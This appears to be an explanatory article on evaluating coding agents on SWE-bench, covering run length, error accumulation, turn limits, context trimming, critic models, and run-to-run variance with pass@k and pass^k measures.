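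Difficulty alone can produce a strong link between run length and failure. Suppose an agent attempts 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Runs on easy tasks end near turn 20 and succeed 90% of the time, while runs on hard tasks end near turn 80 and succeed 30% of the time. The agent solves 72 easy tasks and 6 hard ones, and fails 8 easy and 14 hard. The solved runs therefore average about 25 turns and the failed runs about 58.

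In this example, the success rate falls from 90% to 30% as runs get longer, but no run fails because of its length. Solved and failed runs are equally long among the easy tasks, and also among the hard ones. Stopping every run at turn 40 would not turn any failure into a success, and it could lose the six hard tasks that the agent solves.

Real tasks differ in this way. Song and colleagues ran each of their training tasks between 3 and 12 times and found that most were solved either every time or never. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured a task's difficulty by the share of agents that solved it, and all 19 agents took more steps on the harder tasks.

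To remove the effect of difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The pattern reversed, with solved runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Solved runs were longer on average in 263 of the 416 tasks.

This is good evidence that the usual comparison is misleading, but it doesn't show that extra turns help. On any given task, the solved and failed runs come from different agents, and the stronger agents may be more thorough. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. The weakest agent, SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, typically started editing immediately. If weak agents submit hasty patches, many of the failures on each task will be short. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the differences are luck.

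Two runs of almost the same length can also go very differently, and a monitor that only counted turns could not tell them apart. On a Django task about rounding decimal numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both used SWE-agent and took 37 and 36 actions, respectively. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and spent several turns checking it, and its patch passed. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

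### Agents that get stuck

A fairer comparison would hold both the task and the agent fixed. Bai and colleagues did this by using four runs of each model on every task. They ranked the four runs from cheapest to most expensive and compared the success rates at each rank. Cost is an imperfect proxy for turns, but turn count explained most of the variation in cost in Kumar and Pandey's data.

Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The paper's introduction describes a decline at the highest costs, but its results section reports only the leveling off. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so an agent could spend much more on a task without noticeably improving its chance of solving it.

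The most expensive runs did not do clearly worse than the cheapest, which is evidence against length having a large harmful effect, at least within the range of lengths that one agent produces on one task. A small effect is still possible. Some expensive runs are long because the agent checked its work carefully, which should help, and others because it was lost, so the two could cancel out.

Agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the more expensive runs than in the cheaper ones. Bai and colleagues interpret this as inefficient searching that lengthens the history without comparable progress. Some of the repetition is probably useful, such as reopening a file to check a change, but if most of it were, the expensive runs should have succeeded more often.

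Agents also tend to use more computation on tasks they cannot solve. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 500,000 extra tokens per task on the failures, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million. The researchers suggest that models cannot reliably recognize when they are unable to solve a task. But the extra computation was small in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, where the 11% of tasks that none of the 19 agents solved took up 12.4% of the computing effort.

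Most failures happen after the agent has found the right files, though finding them is an obstacle in some runs. Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether failed patches had changed all the files that the gold patch changes. Depending on the agent, 72% to 81% of them had on SWE-bench Lite, and 59% to 67% had on Verified. For successful patches on Verified, the figure was more than 90%.

In one of their cases, a SymPy issue reported that dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. OpenHands and Prometheus both reproduced the error, then wrongly blamed the way the code handled symbols. Their changes caused new error messages, so they added more code to deal with those. OpenHands's final patch produced the output it expected in its own tests but failed one of the benchmark's tests. The extra turns did not help because the agents used them to build on a mistaken diagnosis instead of reconsidering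 it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found similar mistakes in 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each needs changes to at most ten lines of one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases. In one task, matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The gold patch changes three lines so that the library saves the original value. The best agent instead tried to prevent the doubling, taking 61 steps and editing four files. Faulty tests may explain why no agent solves some tasks, since they can reject a good patch no matter how long the agent worked on it.

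### Do errors add up?

Even if a model works as well at turn 80 as at turn 1, a longer run gives it more chances to make a mistake. The simplest calculation assumes that every turn has the same probability p of going right, independently of the others, and that one bad turn ruins the run. The chance of success over n turns is then pⁿ. With p at 99%, an agent would succeed 61% of the time over 50 turns and 37% over 100.

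This formula is too pessimistic for coding agents, though it is useful as a warning. Claude Opus 5 resolves 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If its runs averaged 30 turns, the formula would imply only about one bad turn in a thousand. Agents almost certainly make mistakes more often than that, but they can run the code, notice errors and fix them.

Recovery is easy to add to the model. Let e be the chance of a mistake on each turn and r the chance that the agent notices the mistake and undoes it. A turn then ruins the run with probability e(1 − r), and the chance of success over n turns is

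(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of turns and repairs 90% of its mistakes, it succeeds 95% of the time over 50 turns and 90% over 100. Halving the share of mistakes it fails to repair helps as much as halving the number it makes. Repairs also take turns, so a successful run with several corrected mistakes will be longer than a successful run with none.

How well agents recover seems to depend on the kind of mistake. A syntax error is easy to notice because the program won't run, but GPT-4 Turbo still often failed to fix its own bad edits in 2024. Yang and colleagues used another model to sort 248 of its failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause. That model attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits and 52% to a patch that was wrong or too narrow. Such a patch may produce no error message, and an agent that has misunderstood the issue will probably write tests based on the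 same misunderstanding.

Newer models are better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled without clear feedback, which fits the idea that they mostly recover from mistakes that feedback reveals.

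The best-known argument that errors do add up is the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord used METR's data on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human one day would succeed a quarter of the time on two-day tasks.

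Under the model, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a certain length should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

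Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change over time. The analysis suggests that agents become less likely to fail in any given minute as a task goes on.

The failure rate can seem to decline as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that agents fail at a constant 1% per minute on half of the tasks of each length and 5% per minute on the other half. The average success rate is then 59% for 20-minute tasks, 40% for 40-minute tasks and 23% for 80-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 59% at 20 minutes would imply only 35% at 40 minutes and 12% at 80 minutes. The averages fall more slowly than that because the easier tasks make up a larger share of the successes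 as tasks get longer.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. Zhao (2026) formalizes it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that, for the kinds of curve researchers usually fit, the failure rate can appear to decline whether the rate within each task falls, stays constant or even rises. A better fit to the same data therefore cannot show which of these is happening.

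Ord's rate applies to minutes of human work rather than agent turns, and a task that takes a person an hour might take one agent 20 turns and another 80. Even if the rate per human minute were constant, it would not show whether an agent is more likely to go wrong on its 80th turn than on its 10th.

### Does a long history harm the model?

Zhao also tested the effect of length more directly, using a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number from the other. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. If length made no difference, the model should have done equally well on the first 24 steps in both versions.

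Two models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps were part of a longer task. In the first experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, short and long versions of 100 chains of steps, with eight attempts at each version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Further experiments with new chains found drops of 9.5 to 14 points. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

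To find the cause of the drop, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 answers. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 answers instead of 24, with the lists unchanged, changed accuracy by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more answers also had a clear effect.

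Carried-over errors cannot explain all of this. In another version, every step was a separate sum with all its numbers written out, so a mistake in one could not affect the next. Accuracy on the first 24 sums still fell by 3.6 points when the task had 48. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate returned to about the level of the short version, which suggests that the later steps were hard because they came late in a long task, not because of the arithmetic.

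These experiments show that a model can do the same work less well when it is part of something longer. It is much less clear whether this applies to SWE-bench, because the model answered in a single response, had no tools and could not check its results. The longer lists also made it harder to pick out the right number and led the model to write about 40% more text. An agent's history is hundreds of times longer than 144 tokens, but much of it is useful, and the agent can look up a file again if it loses track.

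Adding useful text to an agent's context can help more than the extra length hurts. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, on 22 tasks from Verified that all concern xarray, a Python library for labeled data. The model solved an average of 13.4% of the tasks when it started each one fresh, and 39.4% when the prompt included full records of its earlier attempts at other xarray tasks, with their results.

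The added records also made the runs shorter. The agent spent fewer turns searching the code, probably because it had already seen how the project was organized, and it ran out of turns less often. But it also submitted more wrong patches, and on some other kinds of task in the study, it skipped checks it would otherwise have made.

Neither experiment settles whether a long history makes coding agents fail on SWE-bench. Zhao changed the length of a task without giving the model anything useful to read, and Mirtaheri and colleagues added so much useful information that any harm from the extra length would be hard to see. A cleaner test would stop an agent partway through a task, leave its edits in place, and let it continue from either the full history or a shorter one with the same useful information. If it did better with the shorter history, the difference could not come from the difficulty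 of the task or from mistakes already in the code. Experiments that trim the history during a run come closest to this test, although trimming can remove information the agent needs.

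## What changing the turn limit or trimming the history does

Experiments that change a run directly can show more about the effect of length than comparisons between long and short runs. Researchers have changed the turn limit, told agents how many turns remain, cut old text from the history, and had a second model give advice during the run.

### What happens at the limit

SWE-agent automatically submits an agent's edits when a run reaches its limit, but some other scaffolds do not. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as empty unless the agent submitted its patch within 150 turns. One open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, submitted in only 36% of its runs. Under that rule, an agent that has fixed the bug but is running one last test when it reaches the limit gets the same score as one that never found the right file.

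If an agent behaves the same whatever its turn limit, its resolve rate is the share of tasks it would solve within that limit. Raising the limit adds the tasks it would solve between the old limit and the new one. The gain is large when the old limit is low, because many runs are cut off before they can produce a good patch. Once most of the solvable tasks finish before the limit, extra turns mainly lengthen runs that would fail anyway.

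Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the steep part of this curve in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 Verified tasks and limited tool calls, which are close to turns. The model resolved 36.8% of tasks with 50 calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. The first ten extra calls added 16.4 points and the next ten added 9.8.

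The average run grew much less than the limit did, from 46.0 calls to 53.6, because many runs ended on their own. The higher limit raised the cost per task from 18.5 to 21.6 cents but lowered the cost per resolved task from about 50 cents to 34.

Liu and colleagues did not test higher limits on SWE-bench, but on a simulated customer-service benchmark, raising the limit from 10 to 30 calls lifted the success rate from 47.8% to 59.0%, and raising it again to 50 left the rate unchanged. Yang and colleagues suspected in 2024 that raising SWE-agent's $4 limit would also gain little.

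### Telling the agent what remains

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they know their limit. Their Budget Tracker is text that the scaffold adds to the history. It starts with advice on how to use tools when the remaining budget is large or small, and after each tool result it lists the calls used and left.

With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's resolve rate by 18.6 points, to 55.4%. The runs did not get longer and cost almost the same. The model did slightly worse, at 53.2%, with 60 calls and no tracker. With 70 calls, the tracker raised the rate by only 7 points, from 63.0% to 70.0%. This is consistent with the tracker mainly helping agents finish in time, since a looser limit interrupts fewer runs.

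Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, found no such benefit in an experiment with 5,835 runs. They tested two small open models on small repair tasks, each with one faulty program. On every turn the model rewrote the whole program, and the scaffold reported how many hidden tests the new version passed. The main comparison used 136 tasks with four runs each. The cap was about 1,500 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts.

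The researchers separately varied whether the scaffold enforced the cap and whether the prompt mentioned it. Some prompts stated the cap, and others had a placebo sentence of similar length, which described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

| Cap enforced | Added sentence | Runs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | Budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% |
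| Yes | Budget | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered the score by 20 points. It also cut the tokens used per resolved task from 13,720 to 1,179, because failing runs almost never stopped early without the cap. About 144 of the 544 uncapped runs failed, and 136 of those continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. If each of those 136 used nearly that many, together they account for more than 90% of all the tokens in the uncapped runs.

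Announcing the cap raised the score by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, while an irrelevant sentence, used as a placebo, raised it by 7.2. The 2.8-point difference could be chance, but Nabi and colleagues could rule out that announcing the cap helped by even one point more than the placebo. Under a tighter cap, the announcement did 4.2 points worse than the placebo. Nobody knows why an irrelevant sentence helps. The researchers tested only one, and its mention of an evaluation may have changed how the model behaved.

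### Why the two experiments may disagree

A SWE-bench agent could make more use of the information than the model in Nabi and colleagues' scaffold. Their scaffold tested each program as soon as the model wrote it and stopped when one passed, so the model never had to decide when to stop exploring or when to submit. With room for two attempts, it also had little to plan. A SWE-bench agent can spend 50 turns reading code and trying out ideas without submitting anything, so a reminder on turn 40 could lead it to finish a patch before the run ends.

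In describing the SWE-bench test, Liu and colleagues do not say what happened to unsubmitted edits. If the scaffold discarded them, a large part of the 18.6 points may have come from agents submitting work that would otherwise have been lost. That would help anyone who runs agents under such a rule, but a scaffold that submits automatically could provide much of the same benefit without telling the agent anything.

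The kind of limit may matter too. An agent can count its tool calls, but Bai and colleagues found that agents predict their token use poorly. Nabi and colleagues suggest that announcing a limit on rounds might help where announcing a token budget does not. Regular updates alone did not help their model, which scored 58.0% with a running count of its remaining tokens and 58.7% with a neutral message on every turn. Their main model was also much weaker than Gemini 3 Flash, and may have been worse at using the information.

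Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so some of their gain could come from adding any text at all. Their customer-service test hints at this. Agents there averaged fewer than seven calls, and a limit of 50 had no effect on the ordinary agent, yet the tracker raised the success rate from 59.0% to 63.2%. Finishing in time can't explain that increase. But if irrelevant text added 7 points on SWE-bench, as it did on the small repair tasks, more than half of the 18.6-point gain would remain.

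A test on SWE-bench with a placebo message and automatic submission at the limit would distinguish between these explanations. Nabi and colleagues have prepared a version of their experiment for full repositories but did not have the money to run it.

### Deleting old text

A turn limit stops the history from growing past a certain point. Scaffolds can also shorten the history during the run. The simplest way is masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a short note, as SWE-agent did.

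In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of deletion. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on 100 Verified tasks in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent. Trae agent has special tools for viewing and editing files. Across 9,400 runs, they varied what the scaffold deleted, how much, and how soon. The scaffold picked the text to delete at random, without a model trying to identify the useless parts.

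These are some results for mini-SWE-agent when the scaffold left the latest two turns intact. The costs are estimates relative to runs with the full history.

| Deleted from older turns | Tasks solved | Change in median turns | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All reasoning | 74 | +11% | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Half of the tool outputs | 73 | +21% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
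| All tool outputs | 69 | +19% | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| Everything | 59 | +98% | 0.98 | 1.97 |

The agent could lose much of its history and still solve most of the same tasks. Across both scaffolds, only 5 of the 42 combinations with this two-turn delay led to a statistically significant drop in tasks solved, and none led to a significant rise. If old text seriously confused the model, removing it should have helped at least sometimes, so this is evidence against a large harmful effect at these lengths. The evidence is limited because random deletion also removes useful text, and the harm from that could hide a benefit. The typical run with a full history was also fairly short, at 32 turns in mini-SWE-agent and 43 in Trae agent.

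Old reasoning seems to be the safest thing to delete. In 14 comparisons, the number of tasks solved changed by −5 to +4, with no consistent increase in turns. But reasoning takes up less space than tool output, so the scaffold removed less text in these runs.

The agents often fetched deleted tool outputs again, rereading them 1.5 to 5 times as often as outputs that happened to remain. This explains how they could keep solving tasks and why their runs grew longer. In Trae agent, deleting all old tool outputs lowered the number of solved tasks only from about 75 to 70, but the median run became 73% longer and 29 of the 100 runs reached the 200-turn limit. With a limit of 50 or 100 turns, the same deletion might have looked much more harmful.

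Two turns is also shorter than the time agents typically took to return to a file they reread. In runs with the full history, that gap was typically 6 turns in mini-SWE-agent and 12 in Trae agent. A scaffold that waited ten turns before deleting anything would keep more of what agents go back to, though Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

When the scaffold deleted every output before the model saw it, Trae agent solved no tasks, and mini-SWE-agent solved 14 without ever seeing the contents of a file. When the scaffold removed random words from an output, Trae agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. With half the words in each new output missing, 67 of its 100 runs got stuck repeating a command. Only 8 did when the scaffold instead replaced half of the outputs with a note.

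### Why a shorter history can cost more

All 42 combinations with the two-turn delay cost more than the full history once Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues took prompt caching into account, because each deletion breaks the cache from that point on. *Context Has a Price* (2026) expresses the cost of a run as

U + cC + pO,

where U is the number of uncached input tokens, C the cached ones and O the output tokens, while c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input. Deleting old text lowers C, but it also moves everything after the deletion from C to U for one call.

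Suppose a scaffold deletes D tokens, S tokens of text remain after them, and the run has n calls left. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the deletion saves 0.1·D on each call but adds a one-time cost of 0.9·S, so it saves money only if n is greater than 9·S/D.

Removing a 10,000-token log with 20,000 tokens after it recovers its cost after 18 calls. Removing a 250-token output from the same place would take 720 calls, more than almost any run has. Most tool outputs in Kumar and Pandey's trajectories were about that size. Clearing many old outputs at once should work better than removing them individually, because it requires one rewrite instead of dozens. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also expect this, but did not measure whether it saves money overall.

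Trimming becomes more worthwhile as runs get longer. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that with 100,000 tokens in the history, even a simple search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input. In two collections of recorded runs, rereading cached text rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one and from 30% to 73% in the other as the history grew.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, ran Claude Code with and without a tool that shortened command output before the model received it. They used 103 tasks, with 712 runs for each version. Their widely cited result is that removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the agent's bill by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a study of token spending by engineers at the software company JetBrains,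 attribute the increase to extra turns the agent spent recovering the removed text. Weinberger and Hozez are less sure of the cause.

Weinberger and Hozez offer extra turns only as a possible explanation for the change in cost. The average run got slightly longer, from 4.46 to 4.69 turns. But when they compared the amount the tool removed with the change in cost on 100 tasks, the tool had removed almost nothing on 87 of them, and the amount removed barely predicted the change in cost. Tool output also accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could cut the cost by about 1.3% at most.

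These runs were far shorter than typical SWE-bench runs, and Claude Code's fixed instructions and tool descriptions made up about three-quarters of their cost. The 6.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for SWE-bench, where tool output makes up much more of what the model receives. But Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, using a different method, also found that fewer tokens can mean a higher bill on SWE-bench tasks.

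Shortening the model's input can also damage its edits. In a smaller test, Weinberger and Hozez gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the code for 40 tasks from a SWE-bench-style benchmark in Go and had it write each patch in a single response. Compressing the code cut the cost by 59%, but the number of patches that applied fell from 27 to 15. The model had to quote the old lines exactly to make an edit, and the compression had altered or removed them.

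### Summaries and fresh starts

A scaffold can also replace old turns with a summary. This takes an extra model call, but it can preserve conclusions that masking leaves scattered across many turns. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified in *The Complexity Trap* (2025). According to its subtitle, simple masking is as efficient as summarizing with a language model. If so, the agent could probably do without most of the old text that a summary condenses, or look it up again.

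*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Meta and Harvard. When the history approaches a set length, a separate model call condenses the older turns into a structured summary of the goals, the decisions so far, important errors and the remaining work, while the recent turns stay unchanged. Because this happens only occasionally, the scaffold breaks the cache far less often than one that deletes something on every turn.

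The same scaffold lets the agent keep notes in files, which remain when the history shrinks. After a session, another agent can turn the full record into notes for later sessions, including which approaches failed and why. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scaffold resolved 52.7% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent. The two scaffolds also differ in their tools and instructions, so this comparison can't show how much the summaries or notes contributed.

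A more drastic option is to abandon an attempt and start again with only a summary of what went wrong. Liu and colleagues built this into a second system, for agents that search the web. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step determines whether to accept it, continue, or change direction. Unless the answer is accepted, a short summary replaces the full record. Removing the checking step lowered accuracy on one search benchmark from 18.7% to 15.4%, but that step also catches wrong answers, so the loss of fresh starts may explain only part of the drop. The method is attractive for coding agents because it could help an agent abandon a mistaken diagnosis, provided that the summary does not repeat it.

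### Advice from a second model

The methods so far change how much an agent can do or read. Gandhi and colleagues instead added a critic, a second model that reads the trajectory every 5 or 10 turns. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or relying on an unsupported assumption, then gives a sentence or two of general guidance. The researchers trained the critic on comments by Claude Opus 4.6 and told it not to suggest specific commands or code.

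On one Django task, an agent kept running a command that added a duplicate method each time. The critic pointed out the repetition and recommended another way to rewrite the file, and the agent then solved the task.

The trained critics had 4 or 8 billion parameters, fewer than any of the six agents they advised. They raised the agents' resolve rates on Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. These gains may be slightly too high, since Gandhi and colleagues report whichever interval, 5 or 10 turns, worked better. After turn 100 the scaffold also urged the agent to submit soon, so some of the gain could come from that reminder. The smaller critic's results help to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the critic's advice.

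| Agent | Resolved alone | With untrained critic | With trained critic | Submitted alone | Submitted with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

GLM-4.7-Flash often failed to submit, and even an untrained critic helped it considerably. A good part of its gain probably came from finishing in time. The other two agents already submitted almost every time, so their gains must have come from something else. GPT-OSS-120B edited at least one of the right files in 57.4% of its runs without a critic and in 75.8% with the trained critic, which suggests that the critic's advice helped it find them.

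With the larger critic, Qwen3-Next resolved 25.2% of the tasks instead of 20.0%, and the average cost per task, including the critic, fell from 8 cents to 3 because the agent needed fewer turns. This is direct evidence that some turns in long runs are avoidable, at least for weak agents. None of the six agents resolved more than 22% of Verified without a critic, and a critic has far less to correct when a model already resolves over 90%.

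A stronger critic helps more, but it can also end up writing part of the agent's patch. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 8.8% to 26.8% with general advice, and to 40.6% when Gandhi and colleagues allowed the critic to give specific instructions. In a sample of 50 tasks where the critic gave specific instructions every 5 turns, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch directly from the critic on 23 tasks.

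## How much results differ when the same agent tries again

An agent that fixes a bug on one run may fail on the next, even with the same model, scaffold and task. This makes small differences in score hard to interpret. For example, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues saw scores change slightly after they deleted an agent's old reasoning, but those changes mean little if scores vary just as much between runs with the same setup.

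### Why identical runs diverge

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory two runs with the same input would be identical.

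In practice, repeated runs differ, partly because computers round numbers as they add them. The rounded result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Timing can also affect the tools, for instance when a test finishes just within its time limit on one run but slightly exceeds it on another.

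In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured these effects on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. With the model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0.

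Once two runs differ, they tend to diverge further, because each token depends on all the earlier ones and each command determines what the agent reads next. In one Django task, the agent had to make the Paginator class work in an ordinary loop. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

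The runs had many later chances to diverge, so this pair doesn't prove that the wording decided the outcome. Different words can also lead to the same action. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer questions by searching a set of documents, with ten runs per question. Llama 3.1 70B's runs split at the second action on about half of the questions, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on only 4% to 6%.

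### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent run. Three measures describe what happens over repeated runs:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that a single run succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k runs succeed

A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. An ordinary resolve rate, with one run per task, is an estimate of pass@1.

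Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate these measures from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds on c of m runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k).

Each formula gives the chance of its result in k runs picked at random from the m runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, there are 210 ways to pick four runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. A simpler "plug-in" estimate raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8⁴, or 41%. On average, the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high.

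Two agents with the same score can differ greatly on these measures. For example, Agent A might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while Agent B solves every task in 80% of attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |

Pass^k usually matters more for an agent that runs unattended, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it especially for such work. Agent B's 99.8% is useful only if a person or an automatic check can tell which of the four patches is good. If Agent B did the same job every night with no such check, it would have a 41% chance of getting through four nights without a failure, whereas Agent A would never fail at a job it can do.

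If every job is different and each agent tries it once, both agents fail 20% of the time, regardless of their pass^4 scores. Agent A always fails on the same tasks, so its operator can find many of them in testing and give similar work to a person. Agent B could fail on any task, but it is the better choice when there is a trustworthy check that is easy to run, because the operator can rerun B until its work passes.

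*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that requiring every attempt to pass also makes grading noise matter more. If a grader randomly rejected 1% of good patches, even a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of only 96%.

### Where real agents fall between the two

Bjarnason and colleagues' results include these two agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
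| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 99% and its pass^5 only 10%. Its actual results are much closer to agent A's. Over five runs, it would solve about 49% of the tasks every time, 24% never, and the other 27% in only some runs. DeepSWE-preview would solve 37% of the tasks in only some runs, which is a larger share than it solves on average.

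An agent's best result over several runs can therefore be far above its usual score. Song and colleagues report that their SWE-Master model resolved 61.4% of Verified in one run and had a pass@8 of 76.2%. The higher figure assumes a judge that always recognizes a correct patch. With another model as the judge, the score was 70.8%, nearly two-thirds of the possible gain. That model read each patch, the changed files and test cases, predicted the test results three times, and chose the patch with the best average. Someone with a newly reported bug may not have such tests to supply.

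More capable models also vary between runs. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra attempted 29 game-building tasks three times each. It solved 11 on the first attempt, 18 at least once and 10 all three times. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only one task all three times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work beyond fixing issues, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts (pass^3) was between a third and a half of the share solved at least once in three (pass@3).

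The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1, with 58.3%, and second by pass^20, with 46.9%. The pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates, so they are probably somewhat high.

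### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark score is also an estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks that the benchmark doesn't include. If N tasks are a random sample of such tasks, the standard error of a score p is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. The tasks come from 12 popular projects and are not a random sample of software, so the uncertainty about performance on other software is larger.

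The standard error of 1.8 points includes chance variation from both the selection of tasks and the particular run. Agents A and B have the same standard error, but A's comes entirely from the selection of tasks and B's entirely from the run. If both attempted the same 500 tasks again, A would score 80% every time, while B's score would vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

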